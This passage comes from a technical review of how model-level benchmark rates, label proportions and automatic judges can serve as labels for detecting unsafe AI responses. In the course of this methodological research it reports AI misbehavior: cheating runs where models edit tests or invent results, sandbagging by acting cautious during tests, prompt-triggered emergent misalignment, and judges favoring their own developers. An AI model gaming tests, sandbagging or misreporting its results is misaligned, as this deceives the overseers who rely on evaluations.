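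Models with similar rates are of little use for testing or training a detector. For Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, at 8.0% and 4.1%, a perfect detector would score 0.52 and a useless one 0.50. With 1,000 runs from each model, the standard error is about 0.013, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two detectors. Training is also harder, because the bound on a detector's error in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* is proportional to 1/(a − b). If errors shrink with the square root of the number of responses, as they usually do, this pair needs roughly 250 times as many responses as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra for the same error bound.

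With unlimited data, the gap would not matter. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues first showed that maximizing AUROC on contaminated labels gives the same classifier as maximizing it on clean ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) adds that this works without knowing the mixing rates, but that impure groups still make the classifier worse when data are limited.

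Metodiev and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in a collider. They made one set with 80% quark jets and another with 20%, then trained a small neural network to tell the sets apart using five measurements of each jet. With 150,000 training jets, it separated quark jets from gluon jets about as well as a network trained on the true labels. The test favored the method because they built both sets from the same pure samples, which guaranteed the theorem's assumption that the sets differ only in their proportions of quark and gluon jets. They caution that in real collisions, quark jets differ slightly from one kind of event to another.

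### Contaminated classes and unlabeled sets

Statisticians call this setup mutual contamination because each group is a sample of one class with some of the other mixed in. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) credits the framework to Scott and colleagues in 2013. Under this framework, Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs are cheating runs with 37.2% contamination, and GPT-6.2 Astra's are honest runs with 0.8% contamination. The framework requires the two contamination rates to add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to a being greater than b.

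A team that knows the rates can also correct the training itself, as *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) explains. Solving the two mixture equations for u(x) and s(x) turns an average over the cheating runs, which nobody has identified, into a weighted difference between averages over the two models:

average over cheating runs = 1.6 × (average over Gemini's runs) − 0.6 × (average over GPT's runs)

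A similar equation gives the average over honest runs. If the averaged quantity is the classifier's loss, the result estimates what that loss would be on correctly labeled data.

*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (2018) proves that this rewriting is impossible with one unlabeled set but possible with two, as long as their shares of positives are different and known. The resulting field is called unlabeled-unlabeled learning. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* that ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which the shares are 100% and 0%. Because the equation contains a minus sign, a flexible neural network can push the estimated loss below zero, even though the true loss can't be negative, and overfit badly. Researchers commonly take the absolute value to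 prevent this.

According to *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019), no method can learn the shares from unlabeled data without further assumptions. A benchmark publishes a rate for each model, but a model's cheating rate changes with the prompt, so the published rate may not match the share in the team's own runs. This matters because *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) finds that existing methods for several sets rely heavily on precise shares. If Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in only 40% of the team's own runs, the "average over cheating runs" above would be an average over a mixture that is 36% honest. This error would leave the ranking intact but make the cutoffs and probabilities wrong.

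Kumagai and colleagues also warn that performance drops drastically if either class looks different in use than in training, for example when new kinds of cyberattack appear. They address this by adding a few unlabeled examples from the new setting, again with known class shares. This helps with change over time, but the method still assumes that within each setting the two sets differ only in their mix of classes, so it can't correct for two source models that write differently.

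### Learning from label proportions

Benchmarks usually cover more than two models. Learning from label proportions can use all of them by treating each model's responses as one group with a known share of positives. Most existing methods assume that the groups are random, but a model's responses are not a random group. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the grouping depend on the items' content. It assumes that each item's label depends only on that item, so knowing the group gives no further information about the label.

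This assumption is close to McCartan and Kuriwaki's individual-level condition, with the full record of a run as X. It allows models to have very different styles and is easier to believe than the two-model assumption, but it rules out fewer possibilities.

The simplest method is proportion matching. The classifier scores every item in a group, and training penalizes any difference between the average score and the group's known share of positives. Suppose the first two of four runs in a group cheated. Scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 match the 50% share, but so do 0, 0, 1, 1 and four scores of 0.5. For 1,000 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, of which 628 cheated, about 10^285 different labelings match. The choice narrows because one rule has to fit many groups with different contents. This stops working if the classifier can recognize the source model. A rule that gives every Gemini run 0.628 and every GPT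 run 0.008 matches both rates exactly. A perfect detector does too, so the proportions provide no reason to prefer it.

Newer methods add a second training signal, usually the classifier's own guesses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, describe proportion matching as inconsistent with the goal of predicting individual labels. Their method repeatedly finds the labeling that is most probable under the current classifier among those with exactly the right proportions, then trains on it. With only two classes, this would mean labeling the 628 highest-scoring Gemini runs "cheating". If the scores already track cheating even roughly, this training can make them more accurate, but if they track something else, it can make them track that more closely.

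Ma, Wang and colleagues instead use more of the information in each proportion. In the group of four, two different runs picked at random have a 1/6 chance of both having cheated. Scoring every run 0.5 implies a chance of 1/4, so scores that must match this chance as well as the average can't all be 0.5. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 would still match both. The extra information also shrinks as groups grow. For 1,000 Gemini runs, the true chance for a pair is 0.3942, and scoring every run 0.628 implies 0.3944.

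The tests used standard image collections, hiding the individual labels and revealing only the proportion of each label in random groups of images. The table gives each method's best test accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 10 kinds of image and CIFAR-100 has 100.

| Images per group | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, proportion matching | 93.5% | 90.1% | 75.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, moment matching | 94.0% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 66.7% |
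| CIFAR-100, proportion matching | 71.1% | 66.6% | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-100, moment matching | 72.1% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 23.8% |

Groups of 16 work well, but accuracy falls steeply as group size increases from 64 to 128. Putting similar images together made large groups easier to learn from, probably because the proportions then varied more from group to group. With 128 images per group, moment matching on these groups reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and 45.7% on CIFAR-100.

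A test on blood cells comes closer to grouping responses by model, because Ma, Wang and colleagues grouped most of the cells by patient. Moment matching identified 93.9% of cells correctly, against 77.4% for proportion matching. The gap was wider on macro-F1, which weights rare and common cell types equally, at 69.8% against 29.1%. Ma, Wang and colleagues used the test data to choose each run's best version, which inflates the results, but the test still shows that learning can succeed when groups come from real individuals. Cells from different patients presumably differ much less than texts from different AI models, though the paper notes that unobserved traits of a donor could link that donor's cells.

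### Giving every item its group's average

*Some New Results for Poisson Binomial Models* (Rosenman, 2019) tested soft labels directly, using records of whether each of 316,724 registered voters in Morris County, New Jersey, voted. Rosenman withheld these outcomes during training and gave two methods only the turnout in each of 396 precincts. The baseline labeled every voter with their precinct's turnout and fitted a logistic regression. Rosenman's own method looks for the individual probabilities that make the precinct totals most likely. Both used 13 facts about each voter, including age, party and past voting. The table compares their AUROC with that of a logistic regression trained on individual records.

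| Labels used in training | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter's own record | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.859 |
| Precinct totals, Rosenman's method | 0.863 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| Precinct average for every voter | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.724 | 0.750 |

The baseline scores well above chance, and Rosenman calls its performance surprisingly good for such a simple method. Its advantage over guessing is still about a third smaller than with individual labels, but his method closes most of that gap using the same totals. Other methods failed badly. With only four demographic facts per voter, a small neural network scored between 0.47 and 0.54, and one established method scored 0.32 for 2014, which means it ranked voters largely backwards. Rosenman tuned these methods by how well they predicted turnout in held-out precincts, and found tuning extremely difficult without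 individual labels.

The voter data had two advantages over AI benchmarks. It covered almost 400 groups, and facts such as age mean much the same thing in every precinct. None of the 13 facts identified the precinct. If one had, a flexible enough model could have reproduced the precinct averages without learning anything about individual voters.

### Responses identify the model that wrote them

A classifier can usually identify which AI model wrote a response from its text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. It identified the source of new responses with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the choice was between only two of the five models, accuracy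 was at least 97.2% for every pair.

To find out what gave the models away, they altered the responses and trained new classifiers on each altered version.

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original response | 97.1% |
| Its words in random order | 88.9% |
| Its letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Only its formatting, such as headers and bullet points | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
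| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is therefore almost enough to identify which model wrote a response. ChatGPT often uses "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often uses "according to" and "based on". The results for paraphrases and translations show that the responses also differ in content, so rewriting them all in one neutral style would not hide which model wrote them. Using new prompts would not hide it either. In a similar experiment with four smaller models, classifiers trained on one collection of prompts were at least 88% accurate on three others.

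Closely related models are harder to distinguish. Accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, where chance is 25%. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy on that pair fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. Related models are therefore better for group labels, provided that their unsafe rates still differ enough. Sun and colleagues tested ordinary conversations but not long agent runs, in which commands and tool outputs might hide a model's style or add clues.

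If the two-model assumption held for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra, no classifier could name the author of a run more than 81% of the time, even if it knew exactly which runs involved cheating. Accuracy of 97% would have to come from something else. To see how style competes with behavior, suppose that a response also has a style t, which is unrelated to safety within each model. The best source classifier then adds two terms:

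log [p_A/p_B] = log [(a·L + 1 − a)/(b·L + 1 − b)] + log [p_A(t)/p_B(t)]

The first term can't exceed log(a/b), even when the evidence of cheating is conclusive, but the second term has no such limit. For Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, a/b is 1.95, so a phrase that is twice as common in Gemini's runs counts for slightly more than proof of cheating. The first term still helps in theory to rank runs within one model, but in practice, once style separates the training runs almost perfectly, a classifier gains little from learning about cheating.

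Checking the flagged shares may not expose the problem. The detector that flagged 50% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs and 3% of GPT-6.2 Astra's appeared to catch 78% of the cheating and flag 2.4% of the honest runs. It would have flagged the same shares if it had only detected a phrase that is unrelated to cheating but appears in 50% of the first model's runs and 3% of the second's. In that case, it would actually catch 49% of the cheating and flag 16% of the honest runs, and within each model it would do no better than chance.

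The assumption can fail because models differ in how they cheat, as well as in style. One model might edit tests while another invents results, so their cheating runs would look different. A source classifier would then learn the worse model's way of cheating, and could treat the better model's way as a sign of honesty.

Physicists have measured this kind of failure in a controlled test. They use the two-group method to search for unknown particles, training a classifier to tell collisions in one range of total mass from collisions in neighboring ranges. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) reports that this worked on simulated collisions when the classifier's inputs were nearly independent of that mass. When the researchers added a tenth of the total mass to two of the four inputs, the classifier learned the difference between the ranges instead, and it found the new particle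 essentially no better than chance. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) calls such correlations between inputs and mass a particular danger for these methods.

Real searches have had to work around this. In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), the ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that its earlier search could use only features nearly independent of the mass, which limited what it could find. The newer search can use more features because it learns how ordinary collisions change from one mass range to the next and corrects for the change. This correction is possible because the change is smooth. AI models aren't ordered along a scale like mass, so a team can't predict how GPT-6.2 Astra's honest runs would look if Gemini 3.8 Flash had written them.

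### Few groups, each very large

More models should help, because a habit peculiar to one model is unlikely to predict cheating across many. But a benchmark provides few models. Gray Swan's table has 20, compared with the 396 precincts in Rosenman's data. A team may also have thousands of stored runs for each model, and learning from proportions already struggled with groups of 128 images.

*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) studies how large groups make learning harder. It is motivated by online advertising, where browsers now report only how many of a batch of clicks led to a purchase. When items are assigned to groups at random, the paper's best guarantees depend on the number of groups, not the number of items. It also cites a proof that no method can always do better, because in some simple problems the error can't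 shrink faster than 1/m, where m is the number of groups. Under those conditions, 100,000 responses in 20 groups would support about as much learning as 20 labeled responses.

AI models are not random groups, so this limit does not apply to them directly. Their rates differ far more than those of random groups would, which makes the classifier easier to learn. In the two-model case, two groups are enough if the assumption holds. But a model's style affects all of its responses in the same way, so collecting more responses does not average it out. Another 10,000 runs from each of the same 20 models would measure their habits more precisely but would not show which habits are related to cheating.

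## How well model scores and rankings predict single responses

Several research groups have recorded a verdict on every response from many models, which makes it possible to check how well a model's score predicts the verdict on a single response. In these records, the model that wrote a response explains little of the variation in verdicts, and models with equal scores often fail on different prompts. The judges that supply the verdicts can also rank models correctly while misjudging a large share of their responses.

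### Variation between models and within them

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 2,617 prompts from four benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Each model answered every prompt in four deployment setups: a direct question, an agent with simple tools, an answer that the model could revise after a critic's comments, and "map-reduce", in which the model splits the task into parts and merges the results. Gringras excluded 2,696 faulty records from the 62,808 responses and divided the variance of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts on the other 60,112 among the following sources.

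| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Combination of model and benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Combination of setup and benchmark | 1.5% |
| Combination of model and setup | 0.5% |
| Setup | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

The model explains only 1.5%, far less than the 36% calculated earlier for five models' cheating rates, because the models in this study are much closer together. Among the five with complete data, the share of safe responses ranged from 66.8% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An older dashboard for *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives 8.1% for the model and 19.3% for the benchmark, but the newer analysis supersedes those figures.

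A team that gave every Claude Opus 4.6 response the hard label "safe" and every DeepSeek V3.2 response "unsafe" would mislabel 19.5% of the Claude responses and 66.8% of the DeepSeek responses, for an overall error of 43%. Labeling all of them "safe" would reduce the error to 26%. A soft label that used a separate rate for each model on each benchmark would explain about 18.5% of the variance, but most of that comes from some benchmarks being harder than others for all the models.

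The 77.6% in the last row combines chance, grading errors and differences between prompts in the same benchmark. At least some of it is predictable from the prompt. In the sycophancy test under map-reduce, five models gave sycophantic answers 60.3% of the time when the prompt's description of the user had none of the features that Gringras classes as adversarial, and 85.3% of the time when it had two or more. That 25-point difference is almost twice the gap between the best and worst of the five models' overall scores.

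The setup alone explains only 0.5% of the variance, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by about 19 points on the truthfulness benchmark and raised it by about 8 on the refusal benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2's truthfulness score varied by 47.5 points across the four setups, so its score in one setup can be very inaccurate for responses logged in another.

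### What the generalizability coefficient measures

Gringras also estimated how far a model's overall score would hold up on different benchmarks and in different setups. The generalizability coefficient, G, expresses this as a number from 0 to 1:

G = V_model / (V_model + V_error)

V_model is the variance that models' scores would have if they were averaged over all benchmarks and setups of the same general kind. V_error is the extra variance from testing on only four benchmarks and four setups. G is roughly the expected correlation between two sets of overall scores for the same models, each based on a separate random choice of four benchmarks and four setups.

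The estimate of G is 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance in overall scores reflects stable differences between models. Gringras estimates the variance from these differences (V_model) at 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The error arises mainly because models rank differently on different benchmarks. Tripling the number of benchmarks to 12 and doubling the setups to 8 would raise G only to 0.51.

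These results are very uncertain because the calculation uses only the five models with complete data. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which covers everything from useless to good. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and a method that includes the sixth model gives 0.37. The data aren't enough to show that an overall safety score is unreliable, but they give no grounds for trusting one either.

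A high G would not justify group labels, because G describes averages. Even if models differed by 2.6 points with perfect consistency, giving a G of 1, we would learn almost nothing about a single response from knowing which model wrote it.

### Predicting a verdict from the model and the prompt

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of each question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, in a project with the UK AI Security Institute. After removing prompts on which every model got the same verdict, they had 5,067 left. Their formula for the probability that model m responds safely to prompt j is

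P(safe) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ_m is the model's ability on that benchmark, b_j is the prompt's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model has an ability of 0 and three prompts have an a_j of 2 and difficulties of −2, 0 and 1, the model's chances of responding safely are 98%, 50% and 12%. A soft label would replace all three with their average, 53%.

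*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested a similar method against a model's average as a predictor of single results. It covers 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten about safety and six about reasoning. The method predicted 79% of held-out results correctly, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. This comparison is the closest published test of a model-level score as a label for single outputs, although the results mix safety with reasoning and all the models date from before April 2025.

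Taking account of the question cut the baseline's error from 30 points to 21. To do this, BenchMIRT needs other models' results on the same question, which a team usually lacks for prompts in its own logs. BenchMIRT was better at predicting single results, but the plain average did slightly better when Ai2 ranked models by their expected performance on held-out questions.

Both projects also found that "safety" scores measure several things. In the 192-model study, one factor explains 47% of the variance in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explain 77%. These shares describe differences between models, so they can't be compared with Gringras's shares for single verdicts. Models that refuse more harmful requests in two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, also tend to refuse more harmless requests in a third, so results on the third correlate negatively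 with results on the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). A team that used HarmBench scores to label responses to ordinary requests could easily mark helpful answers as unsafe and needless refusals as safe.

In Ai2's analysis, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A classifier trained on labels based on BBQ scores could therefore learn to recognize the writing of weaker models. HarmBench fits the safety dimension well overall, but its questions about reproducing copyrighted text do not.

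### Models with equal scores fail on different prompts

Two models with the same 20% failure rate may fail on exactly the same prompts or on entirely different ones. Their pass/fail results could differ on anywhere from 0% to 40% of prompts, and would differ on 32% if the failures were independent.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of the 134 models with complete records. A test of 40 prompts could distinguish all but 41 of these pairs on at least one benchmark. Across those 41 pairs, the two models still received different verdicts on a median of 1,052 prompts, or about 21% of the total. In more than half of the 41 pairs, the models were different versions or sizes from the same developer. Every one of the 8,911 pairs differed on at least 284 prompts.

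Some of these differences are noise, because a model doesn't always repeat its own answers and judges make mistakes. But the pattern of verdicts is stable enough to identify a model. In a test on new responses from 16 online model services, comparing 500 verdicts with earlier records correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

The pattern of a model's passes and failures can also reveal behavior that barely changes its score. In another experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a test, a simple form of sandbagging. Some models received this instruction only for their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Their estimated ability rose by 0.24 to 0.35 on the θ scale, compared with a median rise of 1.69 when the instruction applied to every prompt. A statistic that measures how improbable a model's passes and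 failures are, given its ability, flagged at least 80% of the selective cases, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, because their results looked like those of ordinary models with higher scores.

Knowledge tests show the same disagreement. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Models with accuracy above 60% differed on 16% to 38%. These figures count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so the models disagree somewhat less often about which questions they get right. Even so, one model's errors poorly predict another's, whether or not their scores match.

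### Misbehavior that depends on the prompt

Condition labels can be badly wrong for models that researchers have fine-tuned to misbehave. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. These answers can be rare, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can be confined almost entirely to certain prompts.

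In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked questions in pairs, one ordinary and one with a reference to the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" never produced a misaligned answer, but changing "road" to "fishing" produced one 8.7% of the time. The rates for two other sea-themed questions were 4.3% and 1.4%, and zero for their ordinary versions. Labeling all the model's answers "misaligned" would be wrong more than 90% of the time even for the fishing question, which had the highest rate.

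Another experiment trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of its training data. A system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without that prompt and 43.3% with it. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove the problem either.

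So a label based on the model's training would be wrong for over 99% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions, and a label based on its excellent score on those questions would be wrong for a quarter of its answers under the coding prompt. If 5% of users sent prompts in that coding format and the rest sent ordinary ones, at most 1.6% of all answers would be misaligned, and at least three-quarters of those would go to the 5% of users who used the coding format.

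A model's average across questions can also mislead about its answers to a single question. With the coding prompt, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but the rate for a question about what the model would wish for peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key shares and found the difference too large to be noise. Ranking these models by overall misalignment would therefore give the wrong order for this question.

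When only a few percent of answers are misaligned, the choice of judge also greatly affects the measured rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers with different judge models and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but unusual datasets. The misalignment rate was 5.9% after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment. If answers were labeled by their model's training data, some answers judged misaligned in these tests would be labeled aligned because the data was harmless.

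### Judges that rank models correctly but misjudge responses

Most of the verdicts so far come from automatic judges, and developers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks models correctly. This is a much easier task than judging single responses. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.7, meaning that it flags 70% of unsafe outputs, and a specificity of 0.6, meaning that it passes 60% of safe ones. Model A is unsafe in 10% of its outputs and model B in 30%. The judge flags

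A: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 43%

B: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 49%

The judge shrinks the true gap between the models from 20 points to 6. But with 2,000 outputs from each model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the judge will rank the models wrongly less than once in 10,000 tries. Its individual flags are much less reliable. Of the 860 outputs it flags from model A, 140 (16%) are unsafe, and 43% of its flags for model B are correct. The judge classifies 61% of model A's outputs correctly, while calling every output safe would be 90% accurate.

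Averaging cancels out random errors, which makes the ranking reliable, and a team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can also correct the two rates. Neither step corrects individual verdicts or shows which flags are wrong.

The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both models. Suppose model B's style makes the judge less likely to flag its safe outputs, so the judge's specificity is 0.7 for B instead of 0.6. The judge then flags 42% of B's outputs and 43% of A's. It therefore ranks B as safer although B is more dangerous, and collecting more outputs would make this wrong ranking more certain.

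Such errors can have simple causes. While testing agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on a factual test. The scoring code had counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer, which mostly penalized the framework that wrote longer responses. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw outputs, and notes that a systematic check of alternative analyses had missed it.

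High accuracy on single responses does not rule out this kind of bias. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which automatic annotators had to spot side effects in patients' notes. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 in their statistical model. An annotator that was 85% accurate and made random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate. One missed side effects mainly in treated patients, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in untreated patients, which led to an estimate of 1.43. Similarly, when comparing models, a judge that is right 94% of the time could distort the comparison more than a less accurate judge whose errors are spread evenly across the models.

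### Tests of judges at both levels

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Five AI models judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if a model's two verdicts conflicted.

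They measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if a judge agrees with people only as often as expected by chance and 1 if it always agrees. They used Kendall's tau to compare rankings of the nine systems that wrote the responses. Tau is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems the judge orders differently from human voters, which can be calculated from tau.

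| Judge | Kappa, single verdicts | Tau, rankings | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8, in line with the common belief that judges disagree with people about many single responses but still rank systems well. The median kappa was 0.217, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.667. Two judges fit the prediction and three did not. The hypothetical judge above would have a kappa of 0.12 on model A and 0.25 on model B. The observed median lies between these values, so such weak agreement on single outputs is plausible.

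The study shows that a judge can rank models almost correctly and still agree only weakly with human votes on single comparisons. The low kappas partly reflect the votes themselves. Each comparison had only one vote, from a person who may have made an odd choice, and the dataset excluded human ties, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. The study also measured general preference instead of safety. It doesn't show that the judges were wrong about four-fifths of the responses, or that the cheaper models at the top of the table are better judges than Claude Opus 5.5.

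Some of the disagreement was systematic. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored systems from their own developers more than human voters did, and all five judges gave lower ratings than people to systems from Mistral and Alibaba. The rankings could not reveal this because nine systems are too few to distinguish systematic disagreement from random disagreement. For every judge, Han and Kim found that tau was within the range they would expect if the judge disagreed with people at random.

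Collecting more verdicts helped only when the judge already tended to favor the system that human voters preferred. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems where human voters clearly preferred one system. With 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the human preference for 22 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so for 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

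An earlier comparison, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found that the best AI judge for comparing single responses is not necessarily the best for ranking systems. It ranked 12 judges by their accuracy on single comparisons, and again by how well the system rankings built from their verdicts matched those built from human verdicts. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, even when both used the same prompts, systems and human judgments. Rankings of judges based on system-level tests agreed much better with each other, although they came from different data.

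The way evaluators combine a judge's scores can affect a ranking of systems as much as the scores themselves. Gao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 18 systems one at a time. Ranking the systems by average score gave a correlation of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. They then used the same scores only to decide which of two responses to a prompt was better, and built a ranking from those comparisons. The correlation rose to 0.88, although the judge was no better at scoring single responses.

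Good rankings also depended on large differences between the systems. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of prompts, agreement with human rankings fell by 25 points when Gao and colleagues included only pairs of systems with similar ratings. These judges are now old, but a small true gap still leaves less room for error. Safety teams often compare similar models or successive versions of one model, so a judge's success on a wide range of systems is weak evidence that it will rank theirs correctly.

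### Validation with known groups

When nobody has labeled any responses, researchers can test a scorer on models they already know to differ. Psychologists call this known-groups validation. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) uses it to validate SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models in settings that lack a labeled benchmark, such as Norwegian public services. One AI model plays the user, the model under test responds, and a third model judges the conversation on a five-level severity scale. The score for a run is the average over eight scenarios.

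The known groups were ordinary models and "abliterated" copies, which had been modified to remove the internal direction that makes a model refuse requests. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the model's size and the choice of judge and simulated user. The model under test had the largest influence on the score, ahead of the simulated user and the judge, and scores stabilized after about ten runs.

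The AUROC here compares scores for whole runs, not single responses. With the main judge, it came from ten runs of each ordinary model and ten of its abliterated copy. A high value shows that the average score changes when refusals are removed, but not that any single verdict is right, or even that the scorer has detected harm.

A scorer can distinguish an abliterated model from the ordinary model without detecting harm. Suppose it detects only a phrase that appears in 50% of the abliterated model's responses and 30% of the ordinary model's, and that within each model the phrase is unrelated to harm. Its AUROC for telling the models apart is 0.60 on single responses and above 0.99 when scores are averaged over 100 responses at a time, but its AUROC for telling harmful from harmless responses within either model is 0.5. A scorer that only counted refusals would also distinguish the models,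 though it would miss a polite lie and penalize a needless refusal.

Gautam and colleagues claim only that SimpleAudit responds to the model's behavior rather than to noise. They leave it to experts in each field to show that the score reflects safety in real use. They also checked judges one conversation at a time, using a much stronger model as a reference. The smallest judge rated as "low" or "pass" 44% of the conversations that the reference rated critical or high in severity. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and the reference model did so for 4% when it judged again. Gautam and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by how many severe cases it misses, because a judge can rank models correctly and still underrate their worst failures.

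## Tests of group labels against individual labels in news and medicine

Researchers who build detectors of unreliable or partisan news have used group labels for years. Judging a single article takes careful reading, but websites such as Media Bias/Fact Check rate whole publishers, so researchers can give every article its publisher's rating. Some also collected human judgments of single articles, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of label. A related experiment in medicine used chest X-rays, where every image had its own label but the network could also identify the hospital it came from. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021 and used classifiers much weaker than today's, so its methods apply to language models more directly than its numerical results do.

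### Classifiers that memorize sites

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) shows how labeling news articles by their publisher can go wrong. In September 2018 the *Daily Mail* reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and much like the BBC's coverage that day. But Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting, so the article is labeled "unreliable". Zhou and colleagues then test what a classifier learns from such labels.

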